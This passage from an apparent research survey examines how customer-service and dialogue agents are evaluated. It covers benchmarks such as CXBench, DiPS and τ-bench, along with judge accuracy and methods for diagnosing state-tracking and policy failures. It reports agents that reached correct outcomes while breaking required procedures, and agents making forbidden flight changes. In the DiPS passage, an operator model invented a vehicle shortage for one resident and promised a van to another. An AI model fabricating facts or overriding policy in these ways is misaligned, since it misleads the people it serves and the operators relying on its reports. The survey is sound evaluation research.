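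Each run gets an outcome verdict and a process verdict. The outcome verdict depends only on the final business records. For the process verdict, a program checks requirements such as the order of steps, and a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judges questions of meaning, such as whether the agent promised a result it could not guarantee. A run must pass both checks to pass on process. Yu and colleagues call a run a false-pass if it gets the outcome right but fails on process.

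Seven models attempted each task once, for a total of 840 runs. The outcome was right in 582 of them (69.3%), but only 116 (13.8%) also passed the process check. The other 466 (55.5% of all runs) were false-passes, so in four out of five runs with the right outcome, the model broke at least one rule.

| Model | Right outcome | Right outcome and process | False-pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 77.5% | 21.7% | 55.8% |
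| GPT-5.4 | 64.2% | 20.8% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.7% | 15.0% | 46.7% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 70.8% | 15.0% | 55.8% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 77.5% | 13.3% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 70.8% | 8.3% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.5% | 2.5% | 60.0% |

GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, got the right outcome almost as often as GPT-5.4, which is two years newer, but GPT-5.4 followed the full procedure about eight times as often. Smaller differences in the table mean little, because with 120 runs per model, only six of the 21 pairwise comparisons were statistically significant.

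The gap was widest in banking, where 94.3% of runs reached the right outcome but only 5.7% passed both checks. In healthcare, agents reached the right outcome in only 13.6% of runs, so procedure seldom determined whether a run passed both checks.

In the standard set-up, the agent can only prepare a draft, and a program submits it after the customer has confirmed the details. Agents therefore could not break the hotel rule from the beginning of this subject by booking before asking, but they still broke other rules in most runs.

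### How far to trust the false-pass rate

Yu and colleagues encoded the law as rules themselves, and software engineers, not lawyers, reviewed the rules. A failed process check therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the agent broke the law. One insurance rule requires the agent to read a summary of the customer's policy before checking whether the caller may report a claim. That order comes from company practice, not the cited regulations. Agents broke this rule in 47 of the false-passes. Dropping it raised Qwen3.6-Plus's score by five points and changed every other result by less, so this rule alone doesn't explain the low scores.

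The choice of rules can still greatly affect the score. When the researchers let GPT-5.4 submit requests itself, its success rate on outcome and process together fell from 20.8% to 0.8%. Nearly all of the drop came from rules that penalised agents for submitting anything themselves. Without the checks on how requests were submitted, the score was 18.3%.

A language model also decides part of the verdict, and 329 of the 466 false-passes failed only because of its judgment. An expert reviewed 120 runs and agreed with this judge on 88% of them. The judge passed 33 of these runs and the expert passed 27, so the judge was, if anything, too lenient. The researchers had used the same runs to refine the judge, so its accuracy on new ones is probably lower. Replacing it with GPT-6 Astra raised the overall rate on six of the models only from 13.9% to 14.7%. Im's results also suggest that judges are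 more often too lenient than too strict. Im's judge model approved at least 10 of 11 runs in which the agent had made a forbidden change, and a stronger judge still approved six.

The pass mark is also as strict as joint goal accuracy, since one failed item fails the whole run. An agent that met each of ten independent requirements 85% of the time would meet all ten in about 20% of runs, which happens to be the share of right-outcome runs in CXBench that also passed on process. So a model can score very low and still obey most rules most of the time. But a strict pass mark does not always produce low scores. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Cao, 2026) also requires a run to pass every check declared for its task, including checks on actions, their order and the final records, and sixteen systems scored between 64.3% and 83.6% on its 555 customer-management tasks. The systems and tasks differ from those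 in CXBench, so much of the gap must come from what each benchmark checks and which systems it tests.

Another reason for caution is that CXBench agents received policy instructions but not the full grading specification, so an agent could fail an item without breaking any rule it had been given. Also, none of the seven models was among the strongest available in October 2026, when the benchmark appeared.

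Despite these limitations, it still holds that every model reached the right outcome far more often than it did so by the required steps. The judge was lenient, so harsh grading is unlikely to have created the gap. But the 55.5% figure should not be applied to other models or rulebooks.

### When the customer is a person

The customers in all these benchmarks are programs. *DiPS* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2026) used human participants instead. An operator contacts residents of a town threatened by a wildfire and has to persuade them to leave. The participants played residents such as Bob, who doesn't want to interrupt his work, and Ross, a van driver stranded on the road with elderly passengers.

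GPT-4o-mini played the operator in three versions. The first had only a short instruction to be calm, brief and specific. The second was also given examples of what successful human operators had said. The third, DiPS, used a component trained on earlier dialogues to choose a persuasion style at every turn, which is an action policy in the traditional sense. None had much of a written policy to follow, so the study is mainly evidence about how models choose their next step.

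Across the four characters that allow a comparison with human operators, the model persuaded the character in 56 of 78 conversations (72%), while human operators in earlier studies succeeded in 68 of 76 (89%). Almost all of the difference came from two characters. Human operators persuaded Ross in 27 of 29 conversations, and the model did so in 9 of 18. Human operators persuaded Niki, who needs reassurance and coordination, in 9 of 9 conversations, and the model did so in 3 of 6.

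In one of the failed conversations with Ross, he explains that the van has stopped and asks for a rescue vehicle. The operator tells him to find a way to evacuate. When he asks again, it answers that rescue units are overwhelmed and he must leave on his own. When he points out that his passengers use walkers and wheelchairs, it tells him to find a safe vehicle. This goes on for 15 turns. In the matching conversation, a human operator says almost at once that a vehicle is on its way.

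Zhang and colleagues call this a "logistical commitment gap". The replies sound like an emergency operator's, but they don't commit anyone to do anything. The success rate was also higher when participants did what their character would be expected to do (77% to 84%) than when they made new demands or otherwise behaved unexpectedly (47% to 60%).

The comparison puts the model at a disadvantage. The human operators had simulated rescue vehicles to send, but the model's prompt didn't include whether any were available. The model made up the shortage it reported to Ross and, in another conversation, the van it promised within 20 minutes to a simulated resident called Mary. A model connected to a dispatch system might do much better. The prompt also included only the last six turns of the conversation (ten for DiPS), so in a long call the model no longer had the beginning. The participants who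 left the script may have been harder to persuade, and no human operator spoke to them. GPT-4o-mini was also an old, small model by 2026.

The study is also relevant to τ-bench and its successors, because it shows that which agent looks best can depend on how stubborn the simulated customer is. With simulated residents, DiPS did worst of the three versions, persuading 63% against 81% for the short instruction. With people it did best, although it led the short instruction by only two conversations (44 of 54 against 42). The researchers then rewrote the simulated residents so that each had an explicit obstacle, such as Ross's need for transport, and DiPS did best with them as well.

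### Forgetting, misreading and giving in

An agent may break a written rule because it lost track of the rule, misinterpreted it, or interpreted it correctly but granted the customer's request anyway. Each cause would need a different fix, but all three can leave the final database in the same state.

*TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to breaking failures down by cause. Three annotators read each of 400 failed τ²-bench runs and looked for the earliest mistake responsible for the failure. In 52.4% of cases the mistake contradicted the agent's instructions, and in 46.3% it contradicted something already established in the conversation or by a tool. If the second kind counts as a state error, then state and policy errors contribute about equally to failures on this benchmark. Most of the mistakes (60.7%) arose while the model was reasoning rather than, for example, carrying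 out an action.

Forgetting a policy here means failing to apply it when it is needed, since the policy itself stays in the prompt. An insurance run in CXBench looks like an example. GPT-5.4-mini drafted a request to review a badly damaged car and recorded the notices the customer was supposed to get. The draft needed correcting, so the agent made a new one. The customer confirmed it and the request went through with the right details, but the judge found that the agent had not properly carried over the notices. An agent that had misread the rule would probably have got it wrong the first time too. In StateTrack-Bench, models could also usually restate a constraint they had just failed to apply.

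The evidence is strongest for misreading. Even with exactly the right documents in the prompt, the best banking agent failed about 60% of tasks, so a missing rule cannot explain those failures. Sierra concludes that models struggle not only to find the information but also to draw the right conclusions from it and act on them. Rules like the baggage allowance make such errors easy, because the agent has to combine membership level, cabin class and number of bags to know what the rule requires. Some of the failures may instead come from forgetting, since a long procedure has many steps that an agent could leave out.

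There is less evidence that agents give in to customers. The basic economy task is a natural test because the customer wants a flight change that the policy forbids, but an agent that makes the change may have been trying to please the customer or may have misread the fare rules. Either could explain the forbidden changes that Im reports. An evaluator could separate the two explanations by running the same forbidden request twice, once with a customer who accepts the first refusal and once with a customer who keeps pushing. If the agent breaks the rule only when the customer keeps pushing, it had understood the rule.

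An agent can also give in without taking any action, for example by assuring a worried customer that a refund is certain. CXBench has rules against such promises, but a database comparison would not detect them. The operator that promised Mary a van may have done something similar. With Ross, it made the opposite mistake and kept repeating an instruction after he had explained that he couldn't follow it.

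## How can an evaluator tell which part failed?

When a customer seems to have been booked into a hotel in the wrong part of town, the cause may be a bad record of the request, a bad search or a bad reply, or the test may have marked a good booking as wrong. An evaluator can ask the model, in a copy of the conversation, what the user wants. The answer shows whether the model forgot the request or failed to act on it, but not the step at which a remembered value was lost. Most of the more precise methods change one thing and rerun the conversation.

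### Swapping in the correct answer

The basic method is to replace one component's output with the correct answer, leave everything else unchanged, and count how many failures disappear. Hudeček and Dušek did this with an oracle belief state, which removed some of ChatGPT's failures but far from all.

Dokme and Heck made a similar substitution one step later, at the search. Five open models each served a simulated user with 1,000 goals. In one condition, a program replaced each model's search with one built from what the user had asked for so far. This raised the share of exactly correct searches from 32% to 98%. But task success rose only from 27% to 42%, so correct searches removed about a fifth of the failures.

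The rest must have other causes. The program kept the model's choice of domain, and the model still wrote the replies. The simulated user and the scoring program may also have made mistakes. Dokme and Heck therefore don't treat 42% as the upper limit for a system with perfect searches.

Gains from substitution also don't simply add up. Suppose a system searches correctly in 70% of bookings and replies correctly in 70%, independently. If a booking needs both, the system succeeds 49% of the time. Making either searches or replies perfect would raise success to 70%, a gain of 21 points, but making both perfect would raise it to 100%, a gain of 51 points rather than 42. The 21-point gain from fixing searches therefore holds only while reply accuracy stays at 70%.

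A different search also returns different hotels, and the user then says different things, so the two conversations can't be compared turn by turn after the first changed search. Evaluators can compare whole conversations that start from the same goal, as Dokme and Heck did here. Or they can keep the conversation up to the mistake and rerun only the next step, which is a cleaner comparison but doesn't show whether the corrected step would have led to a successful booking.

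### Why a constraint goes missing from a search

Suppose the user wants a cheap four-star hotel in the north, and the model leaves only the area out of its search. Dokme and Heck collected omissions like this from seven models, each run on 500 simulated goals, and took two measurements for each missing slot.

The first is whether the model registers that the slot matters. A linear readout, taken just before the model writes the search, gives a probability *p* that the user has constrained the slot. The second is whether the model would give the right value if asked for it. The researchers supply the slot name ("domain: hotel; area:") and compute

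$$z = \log P(v^*) - \max_{v} \log P(v),$$

where $v^*$ is the current value and $v$ ranges over its rivals, including superseded values and other likely values from the database. If $z$ is positive, the model prefers the current value to every rival. The two numbers sort each omission into one of four profiles:

| Profile | Rule | In the hotel search |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | *p* is 0.30 or less, whatever *z* is | The model shows little sign of registering that the area matters |
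| Binding | *p* is 0.70 or more and *z* is negative | It registers the area but leans towards "east" |
| Deployment | *p* is 0.70 or more and *z* is not negative | It registers the area and does not lean towards "east", yet leaves the area out |
| Ambiguous | *p* lies between 0.30 and 0.70, or *z* is missing or too close to call | The measurements don't settle it |

(For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, *z* had to be at least 2.5 away from zero to count. For the other models any difference counted.)

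The mix of profiles varied a lot between models:

| Model | Omissions | Structure | Binding | Deployment | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 7B | 687 | 33% | 6% | 29% | 32% |
| Llama, 8B | 365 | 42% | 8% | 20% | 31% |
| Mistral, 7B | 173 | 35% | 6% | 11% | 47% |
| OLMo, 7B | 314 | 18% | 3% | 55% | 24% |
| OLMo, 32B | 133 | 41% | 4% | 16% | 39% |
| Qwen, 72B | 424 | 35% | 8% | 31% | 26% |
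| Llama, 70B | 780 | 38% | 9% | 11% | 41% |

Binding cases, in which a model leaves out a slot and also prefers the wrong value for it, are rare. The method cannot diagnose the ambiguous cases, which are a quarter to a half of the omissions, and this is a weakness. The totals cannot be used to rank the models, because the models made different numbers of searches.

To test whether the profiles are meaningful, the researchers tried to repair the searches. They kept each search as the model wrote it, added only the name of the missing slot, and let the model fill in the value. They counted a repair only if the value was current.

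| Profile | Qwen, 7B | Llama, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | 93% of 197 | 49% of 72 |
| Ambiguous | 55% of 222 | 13% of 113 |
| Structure | 48% of 230 | 13% of 152 |
| Binding | 13% of 38 | 4% of 28 |

Prompting with the slot name repaired a larger share of deployment cases than structure cases in all six models given this test, by 36 to 81 percentage points. So the profiles predict which omissions a prompt for the missing slot will fix.

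They are weaker evidence about what went wrong inside the network. The diagnosis and the repair both supply the slot name, so their agreement is partly built in, since a model that favours "north" after "area:" in one test will write "north" after "area:" in the other. Dokme and Heck call the result predictive for this reason. The slot name alone also repaired nearly half of Qwen's structure cases, which is odd because the readout had found no sign that the slot mattered in those cases. Either the readout missed something or the model needed only the reminder. In Llama, the repair worked in fewer than half of even the cases labelled deployment.

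### Hiding the old value

A model may also fill in the area with the wrong value, for instance by searching the east after the user has switched to the north. Dokme and Heck looked for such errors in a separate run of 6,000 goals each for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen and the 8-billion-parameter Llama. They examined only searches made after the user had mentioned both the old and the new value. Qwen used the old value in 29 of 753 searches (4%) and Llama in 121 of 884 (14%).

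The researchers then stopped each conversation at the error, blocked the model's attention to the words in which the user had given the old value, and had it write the search again. Qwen then wrote the current value in 17 of 28 cases (61%) and Llama in 47 of 121 (39%). The Qwen count leaves out one case that lacked a suitable comparison passage. Hiding random words or an unrelated value instead corrected 7% to 11% of the errors.

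When the same test was run on searches that had been correct, hiding the current value broke 90% of Qwen's and 84% of Llama's, while hiding the superseded value broke about 1% or fewer. The superseded value was therefore a cause of many of the incorrect searches, and the models did not need it when they searched correctly.

The remaining errors, 39% of Qwen's and 61% of Llama's, must have some other cause. For example, the model might have picked up "east" from one of its own earlier replies, which the test left visible. Four other models made between five and nine such errors each, too few to support a conclusion. The method is also only useful for diagnosis, because the evaluator needs the annotations to know which mention is out of date. A developer who knew that while the system was running could correct the search instead.

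These tests require the model's internal activations, which companies don't expose for most commercial models. An evaluator who can only send text could delete the sentence about the east and run the turn again, but this is cruder because it changes the conversation.

### Checking replies against the database

Other checks need only the transcript. Labruna, Bonetta and Magnini (2026), in *Towards Detecting Inconsistencies in End-to-end Generated TODs*, treat a dialogue as a constraint satisfaction problem, in which every blank must be filled so that all the rules hold at once, as in a sudoku. The blanks are the slot values in the dialogue and any counts, such as "three restaurants".

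Six patterns supply the rules:

- A value must suit its slot, so "north" can't be a type of food.
- Mentions of the same value must agree with each other.
- Values listed together in one sentence must differ.
- If the system says that nothing matches, the database must contain no match.
- If it says that something matches, the database must contain at least one.
- If it gives a number, the database must contain exactly that many.

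In one example, the database has two Spanish restaurants, Taberna and Espana, and a Lebanese one called Beirut. The system announces three Spanish restaurants, then recommends Beirut to a user who wants cheap Spanish food. A solver lists every valid way to fill the blanks in the dialogue, finds that the system's version is not among them, and looks for the closest valid one. The differences between the two versions show which parts are wrong. Here "three" should be "two", "Lebanese" should be "Spanish" and "Beirut" should be "Taberna".

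Labruna and colleagues tested the method on 108 MultiWOZ dialogues, half of which they had altered by changing values at random. Using values from the dataset's annotations, it correctly classified 91.6% of the dialogues as altered or unaltered. Checking each turn separately lowered this to 79.0%, because some contradictions show up only across turns. When GPT-4o extracted the values, as a real system would require, accuracy was 75.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers also don't know how well the method would do on models' own mistakes, which are probably less random.

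The check does not handle the hotel conversation well because none of its six patterns represents a change of mind. A rule that linked every mention of the area would flag the user's switch from east to north as a contradiction, while a rule that linked only identical values would accept a reply about the east because the user once said "east". The check also does not cover procedure, so an agent that booked without asking would pass. It is best at catching replies that contradict the database, such as the invented hotels of 2023.

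### Can a model judge find the broken rule?

Most evaluators check for procedure violations by giving the transcript and the rules to another language model. In *CompliBench*, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured how well such judges work. They created the violations themselves so that they would know every one in each conversation.

The researchers started from the guidelines of real contact centres and had a language model write subtly wrong versions of many rules. A simulated agent then served a simulated customer from a guideline document in which 30% of the workflow steps were wrong versions. Whenever the agent followed one of these, the researchers knew which turn broke which rule. As far as possible, they kept only wrong versions that one judge model had failed to notice, so the violations are harder to spot than average. This produced 318 conversations about flights, healthcare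 and insurance, with about 17 turns and 3.7 violations each.

The judge reads the conversation and the correct guidelines. For each turn, it has to name the rule that applies and decide whether the agent broke it. A compliant turn counts as right only if the judge gets both answers right, while a violation counts as caught even if the judge names the wrong rule. These are the ranges over the three industries:

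| Judge | Compliant turns right | Violations caught | Every turn right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88–92% | 91–95% | 49–57% |
| GPT-5 | 92–93% | 78–84% | 28–47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78–87% | 82–90% | 21–39% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51–57% | 15–27% | 0–3% |
| Qwen3, 8B | 44–49% | 26–32% | 1–2% |
| Qwen3, 8B, fine-tuned on CompliBench data | 87–89% | 87–89% | 39–51% |

The last column, like joint goal accuracy, counts a single mistake as complete failure, so the middle columns are more useful for diagnosis. GPT-5 missed about one violation in five, and GPT-4o-mini missed most. The small fine-tuned judge caught more violations than GPT-5 in all three industries, including two it had not trained on, but its training data came from the same generator as the test. Newer judges may well do better.

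Yang and colleagues also examined GPT-5's mistakes. The most common was matching a turn to the wrong rule, which accounted for 57% of its errors on compliant turns and 70% on violations. Sometimes this is harmless. In one insurance call, the agent says a polite goodbye after transferring the caller, and GPT-5 correctly finds no violation but matches the turn to the rule about transfers. The mistake is more serious on violations, because the wrong behaviour often resembles a different step of the procedure and GPT-5 accepts it as that step.

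The other errors went in opposite directions. On compliant turns GPT-5 was too strict, for example rejecting paraphrases that the guideline allowed. On violations it was too lenient, accepting behaviour that only roughly matched the rule. These errors can partly cancel out, so a judge might report about the right number of violations while flagging the wrong turns. An evaluator who wants to know which rule an agent broke should have a person read at least a sample of the flagged turns and some that the judge passed.

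### When the rule has two readings

If a policy is unclear, even a perfect judge can't tell whether an agent broke it. In *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, Cao (2026) went through the airline and shop policies of τ²-bench clause by clause, looking for gaps and ambiguities, and then read failed runs to see whether a competent human employee could have defended what the agent did.

The airline policy, for example, bans changes to basic economy flights but lets customers change the cabin on any reservation, including basic economy. It doesn't specify whether an agent may upgrade a customer to economy and then change the flight. Some agents did this and others refused, but the benchmark accepted only one answer per task.

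Cao found 15 such loopholes in the airline policy, and they affected seven of the 50 tasks:

| Model | Success on the seven tasks | Success on the other 43 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 32.1% | 64.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 42.9% | 48.3% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 35.7% | 40.7% |

GPT-5, the best of the three on the clear tasks, lost by far the most points because it often tried workarounds that the answer key did not accept. Individual models were also less consistent across repeated attempts at these tasks. Each model made only 28 attempts at the seven tasks, so the 5-point gaps for the other two could be due to chance.

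The shop policy had two ambiguities, but neither affected a task, because the shop's tools block the disputed actions. For example, the policy doesn't specify whether a customer can cancel an order after modifying it, but the tool blocks the cancellation. The airline's tools leave more of the checking to the agent.

τ³-bench separately revised all seven tasks and 22 other airline tasks, changing the customers' instructions or the expected actions but not the policy text. On the upgrade question, the revised benchmark allows the workaround in one task and disallows it in another, and an agent that has only the policy cannot work out why.

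An agent that changes a basic economy flight may be following a reading that the policy allows, so an evaluator can't conclude from the change alone that the agent gave in to the customer or misread the fare rules.

Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyBank*, similarly distinguish an agent that breaks the written rule from one that follows it when the company meant something else. One clause of the airline policy lets the agent offer a certificate for a delayed flight "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation". Agents therefore refused a certificate to customers who only wanted to complain, but the answer key required them to give one. Choi and colleagues treat the key as the company's real intention and the clause as badly written, while Cao considers both readings defensible.

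The two analyses disagree more sharply about a customer who cancels insured flights for reasons other than health or weather. Choi and colleagues see this as another policy that falls short of what the company intended. Cao concludes that no reading of the policy allows the expected answer, so the answer key is wrong. The benchmark counted the case as an agent failure, but neither analysis attributes the failure to the agent.

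To tell whether a bad rule or a weak agent caused a failure, Choi and colleagues wrote a clarification for each faulty clause and three extra versions of each affected task. One version strips the task down to the disputed rule, one has a different customer, and one adds distractions. If an agent fails the stripped-down version but passes once it has the clarification, the rule's wording caused the failure. If it passes the stripped-down version but fails the one with distractions, the rule probably didn't cause the failure.

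### When the score or the simulated user is wrong

An error in the scoring program can put a weak model ahead of stronger ones. Yano and colleagues found that τ-bench treated empty answers and malformed tool calls as technical faults. The program retried such runs up to three times and then left them out of the average. Qwen3.5-4B, a very small model, ended half of its 150 airline runs with an empty answer and still scored 93.3%, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol's 85.3%. When Yano and colleagues counted those answers as failures, Qwen3.5-4B's score fell to 28.7%, while the strongest models' scores hardly changed.

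The simulated customer is another source of false failures. In Yano and colleagues' Japanese version, GLM-5.2 failed 63 runs of the shop tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as judge, attributed 36 of these failures to the customer, 23 to the agent and 4 to the test itself. The customer's mistake was usually to end the conversation too early. In a substitution test of the simulator, the researchers then gave it its general instructions in English instead of Japanese, and the failures attributed to the customer fell to 12.

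Published error rates for simulated users vary widely:

- In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), reviewers found only 4 of 312 replies (1.3%) that a person would not have given.
- Shi and colleagues found errors that could defeat even a correct agent in 4 of 194 banking conversations (2%).
- Yano and colleagues found errors that affected the result in 18% to 24% of conversations with the simulator they chose, and in 34% to 52% with two others.
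- In *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026), the standard simulator failed 137 of 500 workflows (27%), and an improved one failed 34 (7%). Half of the standard simulator's errors were departures from its goal, such as skipping a step.

The reported error rates differ partly because some studies count wrong replies and others count conversations that contain one. If each reply independently has a 1.3% chance of being wrong, about 12% of ten-reply conversations will contain at least one wrong reply. The studies also differ in languages, tasks and what they count as a serious error.

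The choice of simulator can matter as much as the choice of agent. In *UserProxyBench* (2026), the same GPT-5.5 agent scored between 64.4% and 79.6% depending on which model played the customer. In 24.4% of the runs the agent passed, the simulated customer failed a check on whether it had played its part properly. When the customer departed from its goal, the agent's pass rate fell by 51.5 points on average. The most common fault, revealing information too early, lowered it by only 4 points. Early disclosure still matters for testing state tracking, because an agent that receives every detail at once never has to assemble them over several turns.

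*From Conversation to Query Execution* (2025) tests agents on hospital records. In 41.8% of the simulator mistakes that forced a rerun, the simulator left out details. In the hotel conversation, this would be a customer who never says "make it the north" and then fails the agent for searching the east.

Evaluators can avoid errors made by simulated users by testing with real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) did this on 165 τ-bench tasks, keeping the agent and the scoring the same. But people also make mistakes. In *CUEing User Simulators* (2026), agents succeeded in 61% of conversations with human users, and in 75% once the researchers removed failures caused by the user or the test environment. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), the agent was responsible for 48.9% of failures with simulated users and 24.5% with human users. A diagnosis made with simulated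 users may therefore blame the agent for a larger share of failures than one made with real users.

### Tracing the wrong hotel

In the earlier example, a user asked for a cheap four-star hotel in the east and then switched to the north. If the model offers a hotel in the east, the evaluator first gives it the correct belief state and lets it search again. If it now searches the north, the problem was a missing or wrong state. If it still searches the east, it is ignoring a correct state, and a better tracker would not help.

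Next, the evaluator looks at the original search. If it contains no area, the hotel in the east may just have been the first result for the whole town, and adding "area:" shows whether the model can supply "north" when prompted. If the area is "east", hiding the user's first request shows whether the old mention caused the error. If the area is "north", the fault is in the reply, and checking the database will show that the hotel on offer is not in the north.

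If the model finds the right hotel but books it without asking, the booking will pass a check on the result, and only a check on procedure will catch the error. A judge can identify the turn where it happened, but someone should also read the rule, which may be unclear. For example, "Confirm the details before booking" is unclear about whether a user who types "book me the cheap one in the north" has already confirmed them. If two sensible employees would disagree, the company should fix the rule before blaming the model.

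The evaluator should also check that the simulated user actually asked for the north. This takes a minute and needs no access to the model, so it is worth doing before the other tests.

| Symptom | Test | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| The model searches the east, and searches the north once it has the correct state | Substitute the oracle belief state | State tracking |
| The search has no area, and the model writes "north" after "area:" | Supply only the slot name | The model had the value but did not use it |
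| The search has no area, and the model writes "east" after "area:" | Supply only the slot name | The model prefers the wrong value |
| The model searches the east, but not when the first request is hidden | Replay with the old mention hidden | Interference from a superseded value |
| The reply names a hotel or a number of hotels that doesn't match the database | Constraint-based consistency check | Reply not based on the search result |
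| The booking is right, but the model never asked for confirmation | Turn-by-turn judge, with a person checking a sample | Broken written policy |
| Capable models split on one task, and each is inconsistent across attempts | Read the policy for a second defensible meaning | Ambiguous rule |
| A very small model outscores much stronger ones | Count empty and malformed answers as failures | Faulty scoring |
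| The user never mentions the north, or leaves before the booking | Read the user's turns, or change the simulator | Simulated user's mistake |

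## How much does explicit state grounding help?

When an error in the belief state leads to a wrong booking, developers usually respond by giving the model an explicit state. Some have the model write out the state before it searches, while others repeat the state to it during the conversation, train it to act on the state, or add a separate component that corrects its searches. Nearly every paper on these methods reports a gain, but each uses its own baseline and test, so the reported gains are a poor guide to which method works best. The most useful evidence comes from Dokme and Heck, who ran several methods on the same five models and the same 1,000 user goals.

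### A state in the model's own words

A tracker normally fills in a fixed schema. Chung, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2023), in *InstructTODS*, did without one. Their system prompts a general-purpose model in four steps:

1. The model reads the conversation and writes down, in ordinary prose, everything the user is looking for.
2. It reads that note and the column names of the database, and plans what to look up.
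3. It writes code to query the database and summarises the result. If the result doesn't answer the plan, it makes a new plan, until it finds what it needs or concludes that the database has nothing relevant.
4. It writes the reply from the conversation and the summary.

In the hotel conversation, the note after turn 3 might read "The user wants a cheap four-star hotel in the north." Nobody has to define slots first, so the system can work with any database. Chung and colleagues had also found that using a schema caused errors. When GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had to fill in the slots of every domain, they often filled in too many, and they mixed up similar ones such as departure and destination.

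InstructTODS succeeded in 76.2% of MultiWOZ dialogues, the same as the weakest of five trained systems and ten points behind the best. A cruder version with no written state succeeded in 82.2%. In that version, the model answered from the conversation and a trimmed copy of the whole database in its prompt.

Writing out the state did not help here and may have lowered the score by about six points. The comparison is rough because the two versions also look things up differently. Results varied by domain, and some domains had very few dialogues. Attraction probably had eleven, since all its scores are multiples of one eleventh. Pasting the database into the prompt works only when it fits. An airline could not do this with its bookings, so it would need to query them, and a query needs a record of what the user wants.

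Human raters judged InstructTODS's replies more helpful and informative than those of the original human clerks, so a user would have had little warning that about a quarter of the dialogues were going wrong.

### A state that a program can read

Many language models can already call software functions, and Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Zero-shot Dialogue State Tracker through Function Calling*, used this ability for tracking. Their method, FnCTOD, turns each domain into a function and each slot into one of its arguments. After turn 3 of the hotel conversation, the model would write something like

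`find_book_hotel(stars="4", area="north", pricerange="cheap")`

and then its reply. The call stays in the conversation, so at the next turn the model can see its own earlier record.

To produce a function call, the model first picks a function from a list of short descriptions, and only then receives that function's full specification and fills in the arguments. With this method, GPT-3.5 reached a joint goal accuracy of 38.6% on MultiWOZ 2.1, up from 30.2% when it received every specification at once. Heck and colleagues had measured 31.5% for an earlier version of ChatGPT given a plain description of the slots.

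GPT-4 scored 38.7%, hardly better than GPT-3.5, partly because it chose the wrong function more often. When the researchers supplied the correct function, GPT-4's score rose to 44.4%, but GPT-3.5's did not improve. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2 13B on 7,200 dialogues from other datasets. It scored 37.7%, compared with 25.7% for the original model with five examples in its prompt.

These are better states, but the researchers also measured whether they led to better dialogues, this time on MultiWOZ 2.2:

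| Model | Joint goal accuracy | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, as tested by Hudeček and Dušek | 27.0% | 44.0% |
| Zephyr 7B | 32.3% | 57.5% |
| Vicuna 7B | 29.4% | 37.7% |
| Vicuna 13B | 33.8% | 23.1% |
| Baichuan2 13B | 33.0% | 45.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 16.7% | 24.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 25.8% | 27.7% |
| Llama 2 13B, fine-tuned | 37.9% | 44.4% |

Better state tracking did not always come with higher task success. The fine-tuned Llama tracked the state best, but its success rate was 13 points below Zephyr's, and Vicuna 13B had the second-best tracking and the lowest success rate. Success also depends on the reply, and the fine-tuning covered only the function calls. In Li and colleagues' figures, Llama 2 13B was behind the 2023 ChatGPT result on both measures and both Vicuna models were behind it on task success, although they write that every open model except Llama 2 7B beat it.

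In FnCTOD's successor, Ionov, Marshalova and Malykh (2026), in *Call, Reward, Repeat*, kept the function-call format and changed the training. Ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce the labelled call word for word. Reinforcement learning has it produce eight answers to the same turn, scores each one, and makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely. The scoring suits this task because a program can compare a call with the label:

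- If the model makes a call and the label has none, or the reverse, the score is −1.
- If neither has a call, the score is 1.
- If both have a call, the strict version gives 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. The lenient version gives the share of the labelled arguments that the model got right, provided it chose the right function.

The researchers trained on dialogues from datasets other than MultiWOZ, and averaged the results over five runs:

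| Model and test set | Ordinary fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MultiWOZ 2.1 | 37.7% | 41.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MultiWOZ 2.4 | 41.3% | 45.8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, MultiWOZ 2.1 | 39.9% | 46.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, MultiWOZ 2.4 | 44.8% | 52.0% |

These are gains of 4 to 7 points in joint goal accuracy, enough to put the small Llama ahead of the fine-tuned Qwen, which has four times as many parameters. Oddly, the lenient score does not penalize a model for adding a constraint that the user never gave. Ionov and colleagues did not measure task success, and the FnCTOD results suggest that it may not have risen by as much.

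*PyTOD* (2025) goes further and has the model write the state as code that the system runs. Faulty code may fail when it runs, and the model can use the error message to repair it, whereas a mistake in a plain list of slots can go unnoticed. A second language model helps to keep the code within the schema. PyTOD tracked the state on SGD better than strong earlier systems, and kept its advantage as the dialogues went on. But running the code catches only some mistakes. For example, a search for a hotel in the east runs without error even if the user has switched to the north.

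### Reminding the model

Models can often restate a constraint that they have just broken, so a reminder at the right moment might be enough to make them follow it. Structured State Anchoring, which Zhu and Yuan tried on StateTrack-Bench, records the active constraint and repeats it to the model before it answers. A later stage checks the answer with a concrete test derived from the constraint. For "exactly three bullet points", the test could count the bullets.

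The full method raised scores by up to 24.4 points on constraints that never changed, though models that already followed them almost every time had little room to improve. The reminder alone recovered 62% of the lost compliance. The constraint was already in the conversation, so the reminder added no new information and probably helped by putting the constraint closer to the model's answer.

Reminders don't always work, however. When a model failed, Zhu and Yuan reinstated the constraint, which fully repaired 25 of Gemini's 47 failures and 24 of the other models' 32.

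The danger is an outdated record. In a test with seven models and five scenarios, the user changed or withdrew a constraint but the record stayed the same, and the models enforced the old constraint in 26 of 35 cases (74.3%). Updating the record removed the old constraint from the replies entirely.

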